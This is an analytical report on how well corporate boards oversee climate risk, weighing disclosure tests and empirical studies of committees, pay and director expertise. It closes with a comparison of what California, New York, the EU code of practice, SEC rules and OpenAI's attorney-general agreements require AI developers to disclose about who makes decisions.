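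This seems to conflict with the TCFD's finding that governance was among the least reported items in those years. Both results can be true, because the researchers looked at how companies divided their climate text among the four headings, while the TCFD looked for a paragraph that met a particular definition. A company may write at some length about its "climate governance" without describing what the board does. This difference in method is another reason to be wary of any single percentage.

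In a later paper, *How Cheap Talk in Climate Disclosures Relates to Climate Initiatives, Corporate Emissions, and Reputation Risk* (2024), Bingler and colleagues scored annual reports on how vague their climate commitments were. Their software finds the paragraphs in a report that contain a climate commitment and sorts them into specific and nonspecific. The score is the nonspecific share. A report with 20 such paragraphs, 15 of them nonspecific, would score 0.75.

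The study applied the method to more than 14,000 annual reports from large listed companies, covering 2010 to 2020. Companies that investors had targeted publicly, as Climate Action 100+ does, tended to have less cheap talk in their reports. Signing up to a voluntary initiative did not have the same association. This is a correlation, and investors may target companies that were already likely to improve. Still, it suggests that asking a particular company a particular question gets a better answer than a general invitation to report.

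The score has two limits when applied to board oversight. It covers commitments in general, so a company with precise emissions targets could score well while saying nothing useful about its directors. It also measures detail regardless of whether the detail matters. For example, "The sustainability committee met on March 4, June 3, September 9 and December 2" is specific but doesn't show whether the committee did anything at those meetings.

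### A test for boilerplate

The quickest check for boilerplate is to swap in the name of a company from another industry and see whether anything becomes false. This catches the worst cases but doesn't show what the other disclosures leave out. A reader can find these gaps by looking for a named body, dates, documents, decisions and changes.

*TCFD report* (Turner, 2021) reprints a passage in which Legal & General, a British insurer and asset manager, describes its board's oversight of climate change. The description is much better than the cement maker's weak answer.

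| What to look for | Question to ask | Legal & General's passage |
|---|---|---|
| Named body | Which group does the work, and are its members directors, managers or outsiders? | Names the board, two risk committees and an environment committee, but does not explain who sits on the environment committee |
| Dates | When did it consider the subject? | Reports reached the board "throughout the year", with no meeting dates |
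| Documents | What did it receive, and from whom? | Reports from the chief executive, the heads of divisions and the chief risk officer |
| Decisions | What did it approve, refuse or send back? | The group made climate one of six "strategic growth drivers" in early 2020, though it is unclear who decided this |
| Changes | What did the company do differently afterward? | Continued investment in clean energy, with no sign of what the board's oversight altered |

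The passage does best on documents and reasonably well on the named body. It only hints at dates, decisions and changes. The test applies to the text, and Legal & General may have given more detail elsewhere in its reporting, so a poor result doesn't prove that the board is passive, only that a reader can't tell.

Some of the five items are easier to fake than others, and some are more useful. A company can add the name of a committee, its meeting dates and the titles of its papers in an afternoon, without changing how it manages anything. If investors or their software start rewarding those details, companies will supply them. Decisions and changes are harder to fake because something has to have happened, and outsiders can sometimes check it. An answer with only the first three items is still useful because it describes a channel for information, but it doesn't show whether anything has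 come of it.

However, the named body has to come first, because the other details mean little if they concern someone else. A disclosure based on the Blue Bell directors' defense would contain many documents, and probably dates and decisions, but it would fail the first part of the test because it would not identify any group of directors that regularly received the results.

Test-writers also need to allow for years when the board changes nothing. "In March the committee reviewed the flood report and left the investment plan as it was" should pass on both decisions and changes, because it is specific and could embarrass the company if the plan later turned out to be wrong. If only activity earned credit, companies would have a reason to present routine business as decisive intervention, and a board that correctly left a good plan alone would score worse than one that meddled with it.

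A detailed lie would pass all five parts of the test. The test gives readers something to check, such as a meeting that should appear in the minutes or an investment that should appear in the accounts, but someone with access to the records still has to check it.

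## How to judge whether committees and climate experts make a difference

A disclosure can avoid boilerplate and still describe a board that has no influence on the company. To find out whether oversight changes anything, researchers compare companies' governance of climate risk with their emissions. But companies choose their own boards, so a correlation between the two doesn't show that oversight changed emissions.

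Suppose a power company decides to close its coal plants and appoints a climate scientist to its board the following year. When its emissions fall, it would look in a database as if the scientist had made the difference, though the decision to close the plants came first. Committees could also wrongly look harmful, because a company criticized for its emissions may set up a climate committee in response.

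Sometimes a third factor, such as a company's industry, affects both its board oversight and its emissions. Between 2020 and 2023 the average carmaker or power company cut its emissions intensity nearly five times as fast as its counterparts in cement and steel, according to the TPI Centre's *Publicly-listed companies lack credible climate transition plans* (2025). Electric motors and wind turbines are mature products, while low-carbon cement mostly isn't. Researchers who mixed these industries in one study could easily credit boards with emissions cuts that came from better technology.

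The choice of comparison can reverse a result. In *Climate Boards*, Kim, Minton and Williamson (2025) studied directors who had earlier worked for companies based in places hit by major natural disasters. Companies with more of these directors had higher emissions relative to sales. But when the researchers compared each company with itself in other years, and allowed for industry trends, a company's emissions were lower when it had more of these directors. This comparison removes the effect of anything constant about a company, such as owning steelworks, but not the effect of a change in strategy that both brings in new directors and cuts emissions.

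The results can also depend on how emissions are measured. Most of these studies use emissions intensity, usually emissions divided by revenue, to compare large and small companies. A company that emits 500,000 tonnes on revenue of £1 billion has an intensity of 0.5 tonnes per £1,000. If it raises its prices by 25% and sells the same amount, its intensity falls to 0.4 tonnes even though its emissions haven't changed.

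### Committees and emissions

The largest study of committees, *Board Sustainability Committees, Climate Change Initiatives, Carbon Performance, and Market Value* (Orazalin, Ntim and Malagila, 2023), had discouraging results. It used 8,408 observations, each covering one company in one year, from 35 countries between 2002 and 2019. Companies with a board sustainability committee had higher market values but not better carbon performance. Companies that adopted more climate initiatives also had higher market values and emitted more.

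Orazalin and his co-authors conclude that much of this activity is symbolic rather than substantive, meaning that it changes how a company looks to outsiders but not what the company does. A company under pressure can set up a committee quickly and cheaply, whereas replacing a furnace takes years and a lot of money. If investors reward the company for the committee, it has less reason to replace the furnace.

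The finding about initiatives could have a more innocent explanation, since heavy emitters have more to fix and therefore start more projects. The results held up when the researchers checked for this kind of reverse causation, but no statistical check can rule it out entirely. The finding about committees is harder to dismiss, but it concerns only whether a committee existed. A committee that could veto investments would have counted the same as one that met twice a year to review publicity material, so a few committees might have made a difference that the average doesn't show.

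### Management scores

Scores that cover climate management as a whole give a more hopeful result. The Transition Pathway Initiative (TPI), which investors set up to assess companies' move to a low-carbon economy, gives each company a "management quality" score based on yes-or-no questions about what it discloses. The score has levels, and a company must satisfy the questions on one level before it can reach the next.

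In *Deliberate decarbonisation*, Rocamora, Jain and colleagues (2023) compared the 2019 scores of 2,075 large companies with how their emissions changed afterward. They work for FTSE Russell, an index provider that helped develop the scores.

| Score in 2019 | Companies that cut emissions | Average change per year | Median change per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49% | +5% | 0% |
| 1 | 59% | +3% | −2% |
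| 2 | 62% | 0% | −4% |
| 3 | 68% | −3% | −3% |
| 4 | 74% | −5% | −5% |
| 4* (every question satisfied) | 85% | −16% | −12% |

The averages improve with each step up in score, but the medians, which describe the typical company, differ by only three percentage points between scores of 1 and 4. The median was slightly better for companies scoring 2 than for those scoring 3. Most of the difference in averages comes from the small group at the top.

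Measuring the scores before the emissions was a good choice, because later cuts cannot have caused an earlier score. But a company that had already decided to cut emissions would probably have scored well in 2019 too. Rocamora and colleagues write that their result holds "all else equal", but they did not adjust for several factors at once. Instead, they repeated the comparison separately for large and medium companies and for high- and low-carbon industries. The emissions data ended with the 2021 financial year for about three quarters of the companies, so the period is mostly two years and includes the pandemic. Some companies may also have lowered their own emissions just by selling a polluting business to another company. FTSE Russell also has a commercial interest in the result, because it sells indexes built on the scores.

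The same data also show how intensity can mislead. Companies that scored 0 reduced their average emissions intensity by about 1% a year while their average emissions grew by 5% a year, a difference due to changes in revenue.

TPI's own researchers found a weaker relationship. In *TPI State of Transition Report 2024*, Dietz, Amin and colleagues (2024) compared 72 companies using their 2017 scores. Those on level 4, then the highest, cut their emissions intensity by an average of 9.6% by 2021, 2.7 times as much as the others. But when the researchers used the 2018 scores, which covered 151 companies, those on level 4 had cut their intensity by 3.8% by 2021 and the lower-scoring companies by 4.7%, a difference that could be due to chance.

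The pattern did not return after leaving out airlines, which the pandemic hit hardest, or after ending the analysis in 2020. It held only among electricity companies. TPI measures intensity mostly against physical output, such as tonnes of steel, so price changes should distort its figures less than FTSE Russell's. Dietz and colleagues also noted that the FTSE Russell study included no statistical tests, and concluded that there were "signs" of a link but not yet a robust one.

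Even a robust link between the score and lower emissions would prove little about board oversight. Only one question in the score asks whether the company has given a board member or committee explicit responsibility for climate policy. The other topics include targets, verified emissions data, internal carbon prices and executive pay. A high score might predict lower emissions because of the targets, even if the committee contributed nothing.

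In a separate analysis, Dietz and his co-authors sorted 390 companies into low, moderate and high achievers, using both their management answers and how well their emissions plans fit the Paris Agreement. Most high and moderate achievers had board responsibility for climate change, so it did little to distinguish the two groups. A much larger difference was that 89% of high achievers disclosed the actions needed to meet their targets, compared with 30% of moderate achievers. The comparison is partly circular, because the same answers helped define the groups. Still, it suggests that a reader with limited time should check whether a company has disclosed a plan before checking whether it has a board committee.

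By 2025 TPI had scored 2,000 companies. The average was level 3 on a scale that now has five levels, and under 10% of companies met any single requirement of the top level, according to the TPI Centre. Only 2% aligned their capital spending with their long-term climate goals. *TPI Ltd. Chair's reflection on the State of the Corporate Transition 2025* (Russell, 2025) also describes a "disconnect" between the targets companies set and the emissions cuts they report.

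### Pay tied to emissions

A board that ties the chief executive's bonus to emissions backs its oversight with at least some money. Elbardan, Awuah and Konadu (2026), in *Climate Contracting and Carbon Performance*, tested whether this works at 206 companies in Britain's FTSE 350 share index between 2014 and 2024. They recorded whether each company's executive pay included a specific measure of emissions reduction, and only 9% of cases did. They then measured the yearly change in emissions per £1,000 of revenue, counting the company's own emissions and those from the energy it bought.

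In the simplest model, companies with climate-linked pay did slightly better, by 13 kilograms per £1,000 of revenue, but the difference could have been chance.

The researchers then tried to separate the effect of climate-linked pay from the effect of the kind of company that adopts it. They used *instrumental variables*, factors that make a company more likely to adopt such pay but should not affect its emissions in any other way. The two factors were how common sustainability-linked pay was among other companies in the same sector and whether the company itself had climate-linked pay the year before. With this method, the estimated reduction rose to 30 kilograms and became statistically significant.

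The choice of last year's pay plan as an instrument is open to question, because the plan could easily affect this year's emissions directly, and the same green-minded management may have been behind both. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot fully rule out these problems. As a further check, they paired companies that had climate-linked pay with otherwise similar companies that didn't, and found a significant reduction of 17 kilograms. Pairing accounts only for differences that appear in the data, so it would miss, for example, a chief executive's private enthusiasm for wind power.

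The paper's comparison between types of bonus is more persuasive. General sustainability pay, which might reward anything from staff diversity to recycling, had no measurable link with emissions. Emissions were linked with pay tied to specific climate measures, and with an index that gave higher scores when more of the pay depended on climate and when the measure was a number. If green-minded management explained all of this, we would expect general sustainability pay to show at least some link too.

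The link was stronger in carbon-intensive industries and among companies that take part in emissions trading, where each tonne of emissions has a price. In low-emitting industries, Elbardan and colleagues found no reduction in emissions, but climate-linked pay was associated with modestly better environmental ratings. Companies with few emissions to cut, such as software companies, can apparently still improve their image by linking pay to climate goals.

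They also found that climate-linked pay worked better at companies with stronger climate governance, particularly for emissions from the companies' own operations. One measure of governance was whether the company had a board committee or a named board position responsible for climate. Another also counted whether the company included climate risk in its strategic planning and had outsiders verify its emissions data.

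This result and the finding that sustainability committees do not improve carbon performance could both be right, because the two studies differ in countries, years and methods. One explanation for the apparent conflict may be that a committee makes little difference alone but helps when it has a specific target to enforce and reliable numbers to show whether the target is being met. Neither study tested this directly.

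### Who counts as a climate expert

Committees need members who can understand what managers tell them, so investors often ask whether any director is a climate expert. The answer depends heavily on how "climate expert" is defined.

The index and research company MSCI uses a fairly strict one. A director qualifies through at least one of six kinds of background:

- an executive job that required technical climate knowledge
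- a professional certificate or graduate degree related to climate change
- a leading role in a climate-related industry network or nonprofit
- a senior or expert climate role in government
- an academic post in a climate, clean energy or environmental field
- a senior position as a climate or environmental consultant

A biography that merely mentions "climate expertise" does not count. That rule matters because companies write the biographies.

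MSCI's *Who's the Climate Expert on Board?* (2024) covered 1,986 directors at 164 of the heavy emitters that Climate Action 100+ engages with, a group in which about nine in ten companies say their board oversees climate risk. Of these directors, 78 (4%) met the definition of a climate expert. The experts were spread out, so 35% of the 164 companies had at least one, but only 11% had more than one. The share with at least one was 48% in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, 36% in the Americas and 20% in Asia and the Pacific.

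An earlier study from New York University's Stern School of Business, *U.S. Corporate Boards Suffer from Inadequate Expertise in Financially Material ESG Matters* (Whelan, 2021), reviewed the biographies of 1,188 directors at the hundred largest American companies. About 29% had a relevant environmental, social or governance credential. Only 6% had an environmental one, and only a handful had one in climate specifically. Someone could therefore quote 29%, 6% or nearly zero from the same biographies to suit their argument. The difference between that near-zero figure and MSCI's 4% doesn't show that boards gained expertise between 2021 and 2024, because MSCI looked at heavy emitters worldwide and used its own criteria.

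Counting climate experts doesn't show whether they change anything. In March 2024 MSCI produced a separate, clients-only paper on directors' climate expertise and companies' climate targets, so the public cannot check its results. Targets would also be a weaker test than emissions because of the gap TPI's chair described.

### Directors with experience of disasters

The study by Kim and colleagues comes closest to testing whether individual directors affect emissions, but it measures directors' experience rather than their expertise. A director who once worked in a town that a hurricane destroyed may know nothing about carbon accounting.

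The researchers used a database of natural disasters in American counties and selected the climate-related ones that caused at least $1 billion of inflation-adjusted damage in a county in a single month. They then used directors' career histories to check who had disaster experience. A director qualified if one of these disasters struck the county of an earlier employer's headquarters while the director worked for that employer. This measure is rough, because the director might have been traveling that month or working at a branch far from headquarters.

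The study covered 2,636 listed American companies. The average board had about ten directors, two of whom had disaster experience.

The next step was to check whether these directors had different values from other directors. They were two percentage points more likely to be involved with a charity, compared with a normal rate of about 14%. The difference is modest, and charity work is only a loose sign of concern about the climate.

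The researchers compared each company's emissions over time. An increase from two directors with disaster experience to three was associated with a 4% reduction in the intensity of the company's own emissions, or 6% when emissions from purchased energy were included. These companies also became more likely to report that the board had ultimate responsibility for climate policy, to set emissions targets and to link managers' pay to climate goals.

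Several further comparisons make a coincidence less likely. Disasters that caused less than $1 billion of damage had no detectable effect. The link appeared among heavy emitters and larger companies but not among light emitters or smaller ones. It was also stronger for independent directors than for insiders, whereas one might expect the reverse if chief executives had simply picked like-minded directors. The study also found little sign that chief executives were responsible for the link.

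The link also varied by committee. For every ten directors on the board, one more director with disaster experience on the sustainability committee was associated with 8% lower emissions intensity. The researchers also found a clear link for the audit and governance committees, but not for the risk, finance or pay committees. They take this as evidence that disasters change directors' values rather than teach them about financial risk, since directors who had learned about financial risk should have had the most influence on the risk committee. However, directors can ask to join a particular committee, so those on the sustainability committee may already have cared about climate change.

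None of these comparisons fully solves the problem that companies choose their directors, so the researchers also looked at directors' deaths, which change a board for reasons unrelated to climate strategy. They matched each company where a director with disaster experience had died to a similar company in the same industry that had not lost such a director. They then compared how the two companies' emissions changed between the five years before the death and the five years after it. This is a *difference-in-differences* design. If both companies' emissions would otherwise have changed by the same amount, any difference between the two changes is the effect of losing the director.

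After the death, the intensity of the company's own emissions rose by 16% relative to the matched company. This is the strongest evidence that particular directors matter, but the sample was only 204 companies, including the matched ones. When the researchers added emissions from purchased energy, the effect shrank and was no longer statistically significant. They suggest existing energy contracts might explain this, and an increase did appear once they limited how much purchased energy could count, but they made that adjustment after seeing the first result.

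Losing one director also seems to have had about four times the effect of gaining one, which is odd and may simply mean that the estimate is imprecise. The matched companies had not lost a director with disaster experience, so the test cannot fully separate the loss of that experience from the disruption that follows any director's death. Comparing these companies with others that had lost a director *without* disaster experience would have addressed this problem.

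### Directors' political donations

Lerner and Osgood (2025), in *Greens in the boardroom*, measured what directors appear to believe. They matched about 88,000 directors of American public companies with records of political donations from 1990 to 2023. A candidate counted as green if at least half of the money environmental groups spent on the race supported that candidate. A director counted as "light green" in a given period if at least half of their donations went to green candidates, and "dark green" if all did.

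An advantage of using donations as a measure is that directors give their own money and don't do it to improve the company's annual report. But only 39% of the directors gave anything, and a single donation to an old friend who happened to be a green candidate could get a director classified as dark green.

Companies with greener boards were somewhat more likely to act on climate. Compared with a company whose board was near the bottom of the range, one whose board was near the top was predicted to be 1.2 percentage points more likely to report emissions to CDP, 1.1 points more likely to appoint a chief sustainability officer and 0.7 points more likely to join a pro-climate business group. Fewer than 10% of the companies did any of these things in a given year, so the differences are less trivial than they look. But they are differences in policies and memberships, not emissions. Executives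 and existing directors also strongly influence who gets nominated, so a company that was already turning green may have recruited green directors.

Neither study says anything about whether a climate expert improves a board. The table applies the different measures to four invented directors.

| Invented director | MSCI: expertise | Kim and colleagues: experience | Lerner and Osgood: belief |
|---|---|---|---|
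| Former head of engineering at a wind power company, no donations | Yes | No | No |
| Retired banker whose old employer was based in a county that a $3 billion hurricane struck | No | Yes | No |
| Lawyer who gave $500 to one green candidate for the Senate | No | No | Yes |
| Former retail executive whose biography lists "climate expertise" | No | No | No |

Only the retail executive would be sure to appear as a climate expert in the company's own list of directors' skills.

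### The SEC's proposal to disclose expertise

The SEC's March 2022 climate disclosure proposal, which led to the 2024 rules, would have required companies to state whether any director had expertise in climate-related risks and to describe that expertise in detail. Companies would not have had to appoint an expert, but a company without one would have had to publicly answer no or leave the question unanswered.

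Supporters argued that directors who don't understand a subject depend completely on the managers they supervise. An expert is more likely to notice what a report leaves out. Investors vote on directors, so they can reasonably expect to know whether the board has such an expert, and disclosing this would cost a company very little.

Opponents replied that a disclosure requirement would pressure companies to appoint climate experts to their boards. Few climate experts have experience running large companies, as MSCI's count of 78 suggests, and a company might fill a seat with a specialist who had little to contribute on anything else. The other directors might then leave climate to the specialist. Boards can also hire advisers, as they do for complicated mergers. Some companies worried that a director publicly described as an expert would be easier to sue, and the proposal did not explicitly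 protect against that.

Another weakness was that the SEC did not define climate expertise, so companies would have decided for themselves who qualified. They might well have counted the retail executive in the table. In time, reporting that the board had a climate expert could have become as common and uninformative as reporting that the board oversees climate risk.

The SEC left the proposed requirement to disclose directors' climate expertise out of its final rules in March 2024. It also dropped proposals that companies name the directors responsible for climate risk and say how often the board discussed it. Companies had complained that the governance questions were too prescriptive, and the SEC largely accepted this. It kept a requirement to describe the relevant expertise of the *managers* responsible for climate risk, but that requirement never took effect because of lawsuits. In 2023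 the SEC had abandoned a similar proposal about directors' cybersecurity expertise, reasoning that directors with broad experience of risk and strategy can often oversee technical subjects effectively without being specialists.

That reasoning is plausible, but the studies of climate governance neither support nor refute it. They have mostly measured committees, pay, experience and beliefs. The SEC had no good evidence that climate experts on boards reduce emissions or losses, though it had much better evidence for another kind of expert.

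### The precedent of the financial expert

After the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002. Section 407 required the SEC to make public companies disclose whether their audit committee, which supervises the accounts, includes at least one "financial expert". Under the SEC's rule, a company must name the expert and say whether that person is independent, or explain why it has no expert.

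This rule defines an expert as someone who understands accounting principles and financial statements, can judge how the company applies those principles to its estimates, and has experience preparing, auditing, analyzing or evaluating comparable accounts, or supervising people who do. The expert must also understand internal controls and what an audit committee does. Under the rule, naming someone as the expert doesn't increase that person's legal duties or liability, or reduce anyone else's.

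The SEC first proposed a narrower definition of an audit committee financial expert, centered on accounting experience. Companies objected that too few people would qualify, and the final definition also includes people who have supervised accountants, such as former chief executives.

Research suggests that this compromise mattered. DeFond, Hann and Hu (2005), in *Does the Market Value Financial Expertise on Audit Committees of Boards of Directors?*, looked at share prices around the appointment of 702 outside directors to audit committees. Prices rose when the new member had accounting expertise but did not react when the member qualified only under the broader definition. The rise was concentrated among companies whose governance was already fairly strong, so investors seem to have valued an accountant more when the board was likely to listen.

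Share prices show what investors expect, not what directors later do. Agrawal and Chadha (2005), in *Corporate Governance and Accounting Scandals*, compared 159 companies that had to correct their published earnings with similar companies that didn't. Corrections were less likely where an independent director on the board or audit committee had a background in accounting or finance. The independence of the board or committee alone made no measurable difference. Here too, companies with honest accounts may find it easier to recruit such directors, but the study at least looks at a failure that these experts are supposed to prevent.

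The climate proposal had several disadvantages in comparison. Accounting has a licensed profession and an agreed set of rules, and a corrected earnings figure is a visible sign that something went wrong. Climate expertise covers everything from atmospheric physics to carbon markets, and it is much less clear what failure a climate expert should prevent. The financial expert also sits on the audit committee, which under Sarbanes-Oxley appoints a listed company's outside auditor, sets the auditor's pay and oversees its work. A climate expert on a committee that only gives advice would have no comparable authority.

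### ExxonMobil in 2021

Investors can challenge directors' expertise without a disclosure rule. In December 2020 Engine No. 1, a new investment firm that owned about 0.02% of ExxonMobil, began a campaign to replace four of the oil company's directors. It argued that ExxonMobil had earned poor returns, had no credible plan for a world that used less oil, and had no outside directors with experience of running a successful energy business.

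The firm's candidates included a former chief executive of an oil refining company, a former executive who had built up a renewable fuels business and a former US government energy official. These three won seats on the twelve-member board at the annual meeting in May 2021. Large pension funds and asset managers supported some or all of the firm's candidates. The former refining executive probably wouldn't have met MSCI's definition of a climate expert. The campaign was as much about energy experience and the company's financial results as about climate.

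It is hard to say what the new directors achieved. In January 2022 ExxonMobil announced that it aimed to reach net zero emissions from its own operations by 2050, a goal that leaves out the much larger emissions from burning the fuel it sells. In 2023 it agreed to buy Pioneer Natural Resources, a large oil and gas producer, for about $60 billion. Competitors that had not lost a board election were making similar pledges and acquisitions at the time.

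The outcome of the election depended on who controlled the votes. ExxonMobil had no dominant shareholder, so a firm with a tiny stake could win by persuading other investors. If a founder had held most of the votes, the same candidates would have lost despite their expertise.

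## What the law already requires AI developers to say about who decides

Securities law requires listed companies to publish who sits on their boards and who holds large blocks of their shares, so ExxonMobil's investors knew both. A private AI developer has no such duty, and until 2025 hardly any law required it to explain how it decides what to build or release. California, New York and the European Union have since adopted rules for frontier developers, and OpenAI has made commitments to two attorneys general. Most of the rules concern how a company tests and protects its models. They require much less disclosure about the people in charge, and some of that information goes only to officials.

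### California's SB 53

California's law, which took effect in January 2026, requires each large frontier developer to publish a framework describing how it "approaches" ten subjects. Only the ninth is directly about governance: "instituting internal governance practices to ensure implementation of these processes".

A company could respond by naming a committee of directors and explaining its powers, but it could probably also comply by writing that a group of senior leaders regularly reviews the framework. A California State Assembly committee noted in its analysis that the bill sets no particular standards for the disclosures. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) compared the law with ten principles, including governance and accountability, and found only partial or vague alignment.

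The framework must also cover how the developer reviews risk assessments "as part of the decision" to release a model or use it extensively inside the company, and how it updates the framework itself. In both cases the developer has to describe a process but doesn't have to identify who makes the decision. The list of required subjects doesn't include the start of a training run.

A developer must also comply with its own framework, so the law constrains a company more when it volunteers details. Suppose one framework requires a committee of directors to approve every release in writing, and another commits senior leadership only to considering safety before release. The first company breaks the law if it skips the vote. A violation by the second would be hard to prove because it committed to so little. The first company may also have to mention the vote in the transparency report it publishes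 with each new model, which must summarize the steps it took to follow the framework. A cautious lawyer would therefore recommend the vaguer wording.

Anyone can read the framework, except for text the developer redacts to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The developer must describe and justify any redactions as far as those concerns allow. If it makes a material change to the framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version and the reasons for the change, so the public may learn of a weaker rule after the company has started using it.

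Developers send summaries of the risks from internal use to California's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months. These summaries are exempt from the state's public records law.

The law mentions directors only in its whistleblower provisions. A large developer must give employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents an anonymous way to report serious dangers or violations. It must share those reports and its responses at least quarterly with its officers and directors, except any whom the employee accuses. This gives directors the kind of channel that Blue Bell's board allegedly lacked, though only for problems an employee chooses to report. Quarterly reporting is also slow. The employee gets monthly updates on the investigation, so they may know more about it than the board does.

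The law prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, about how a company manages it, and about whether a large developer follows its framework. It exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. A large developer that makes a false statement or fails to publish a required document faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any company the law counts as large. Only the attorney general can sue to collect the penalty.

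### New York's RAISE Act

New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and an amended version the following March, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The state opened its registration portal in November 2026, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). A week later, the attorney general announced a dedicated enforcement unit, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

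The amended text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same size thresholds as California's law and repeats its ten subjects almost word for word. One small difference is that New York requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each subject, which could give the attorney general a better argument against a framework that covers governance in one sentence.

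An earlier version from the New York State Senate would have required a developer's safety protocol to "designate senior personnel to be responsible for ensuring compliance". The amended law instead requires a developer to give the state three contacts who can answer official inquiries. These contacts could easily be lawyers with no say over a release.

New York, unlike California, requires large developers to file an ownership statement with an office in the state's Department of Financial Services before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model there. If the company or its ultimate parent is private, the statement must name everyone who beneficially owns at least 5% of the developer or has done so in the past five years. If the owner or parent is publicly traded, the threshold rises to 50%. The company must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the information changes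 materially.

A list of owners doesn't fully show who holds control rights. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, held about 26% of the company after its 2025 restructuring. A list at that time would have included the foundation but not its right to appoint the company's directors. A founder of a publicly traded company could hold most of the votes through special shares while owning much less than half of the stock. Whether that founder belongs on the list depends on how the state interprets an "interest" in the developer.

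It is also unclear whether outsiders will see these lists. The office must publish the names of the developers that file, without their contact details, but the law doesn't specify whether it will also name their owners. The law exempts incident reports and assessments of internal use from public records requests, but not ownership statements, so a journalist might be able to get one unless another exemption applies.

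The office can charge $1,000 a day for a false or missing ownership statement. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation like those California penalizes, and up to $3 million for each later one. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) notes that New York has no equivalent of California's whistleblower protections. New York therefore does not require quarterly reports from employees to directors.

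### The European code of practice

The European Union's AI Act covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model has such risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The Act does not specify how a company should organize its oversight. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) provides those details in its chapter on safety and security.

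The code is voluntary, and a company can show in other ways that it complies with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and several other developers signed the code in 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

Under the chapter's eighth commitment, a company divides responsibility for systemic risk into four parts. The last column below shows an arrangement that would normally satisfy the code at a large company.

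| Responsibility | What it involves | Who could hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Supervising how the company assesses and reduces risk | A committee of the board, or another independent body |
| Ownership | Managing the risks from the models and responding to serious incidents | Executives who run research or products |
| Support and monitoring | Helping with risk assessments and checking how the company manages risk | An executive who does not run research or products, such as a chief risk officer |
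| Assurance | Telling the overseers whether the process is adequate | The head of internal audit or an outside auditor |

Separating the second and third parts is useful because the executive who wants to launch a product isn't the only one telling the board that it is safe. The code is much more definite about this than either state law. Still, a company could satisfy the commitment with a committee that oversees the process but can only give advice about the result.

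The company's framework must describe how it has allocated the four responsibilities and how it approves changes to the framework. The European Commission's AI Office receives the full text. The company has to publish only a summary, with sensitive commercial information removed if it chooses, and only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. A company could decide that it isn't necessary to tell the public which committee holds which responsibility.

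Signatories also send the AI Office a report on each model, which must explain how the company decided to go ahead with it, including whether anyone outside the company influenced the decision. No other rule so directly requires companies to explain a particular decision. But the public summary needs only high-level descriptions of the risk assessment and the protections, so the company doesn't have to publish the account of the decision it gives the regulator.

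The Commission can enforce the obligations from August 2, 2026, a year after they began, according to *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), published by a website that explains the EU Artificial Intelligence Act. It can fine a company up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaching the Act or for giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to its requests for information. Breaking a promise in the code of practice isn't automatically a breach of the Act.

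### American securities rules

Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft are listed in the United States, so they must also follow the SEC's rules for public companies. The general rule on disclosing the board's role in risk oversight is as loose for AI as it is for climate. A company can comply with a paragraph on its audit committee that never mentions AI, and the rule mainly covers risks that could hurt the company and its shareholders.

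A company's disclosure about who decides belongs in its proxy statement. The SEC doesn't require it in the prospectus for a first sale of shares, so Anthropic's prospectus did not have to include it. Many companies cover the subject there anyway.

The SEC requires more disclosure about cybersecurity. Under a 2023 rule, a company's annual report must describe how the board oversees cyber risk, identify any responsible committee and explain how that committee receives information. It must also describe management's role and the responsible managers' relevant expertise. These requirements are similar to the TCFD's governance questions. The SEC rule would cover the theft of a model from a developer's servers, if that risk is material, but not the company's decision to release a dangerous model.

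Securities law's strongest disclosure requirements concern control rights. A listed company must disclose who owns more than 5% of any class of its voting shares, how many votes each class carries, and any arrangement that lets someone choose a director. It must also publicly file its certificate of incorporation and bylaws. Anyone can therefore find out that Mark Zuckerberg holds most of the votes at Meta but owns a much smaller share of its stock.

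The SEC also requires a company to report when a director resigns because of a dispute with the company over its operations, policies or practices. The company must file the report within four business days and describe the dispute. If the director stays on the board, the company does not have to disclose the disagreement.

False statements are riskier under securities law than under the AI laws, because both shareholders and the SEC can sue. If a prospectus is false, investors can often recover money from the company without proving that it meant to mislead them, and directors may be liable unless they investigated with reasonable care. But American courts often dismiss claims about phrases such as "robust oversight" because no reasonable investor would rely on them.

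### OpenAI's agreements with two attorneys general

The most specific commitments apply only to OpenAI. Its nonprofit parent is a Delaware corporation based in California, and the attorneys general of both states supervise charities. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the attorneys general used that authority to negotiate conditions. Delaware's attorney general, Kathleen Jennings, set them out in a statement of no objection, and California's, Rob Bonta, signed a memorandum of understanding with OpenAI.

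Under the agreements, OpenAI's safety and security committee consists of directors of the nonprofit foundation. It can require further protections or halt a release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The foundation appoints the directors of the business and can remove them. On safety and security, those directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

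The agreements also limit how far directors can supervise themselves. The committee's chair can't sit on the business's board but may attend its meetings as an observer. Within a year of the restructuring, at least two of the foundation's directors, including the chair, had to have no seat on the business's board.

Both attorneys general published the terms, so the public knows more about this committee's formal powers than about those of most boards. But the agreements are mostly a one-time disclosure. OpenAI must notify the attorneys general of significant governance changes, but it doesn't have to publish how often the committee meets, what it reads or whether it has ever delayed a model. If OpenAI broke the terms, the attorneys general could take it to court, but members of the public generally could not.

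OpenAI's business and Anthropic are public benefit corporations, companies that commit in their founding documents to a purpose besides profit. Delaware law requires such companies to send shareholders a statement at least every two years on how they have promoted that purpose. By default, they don't have to publish it.

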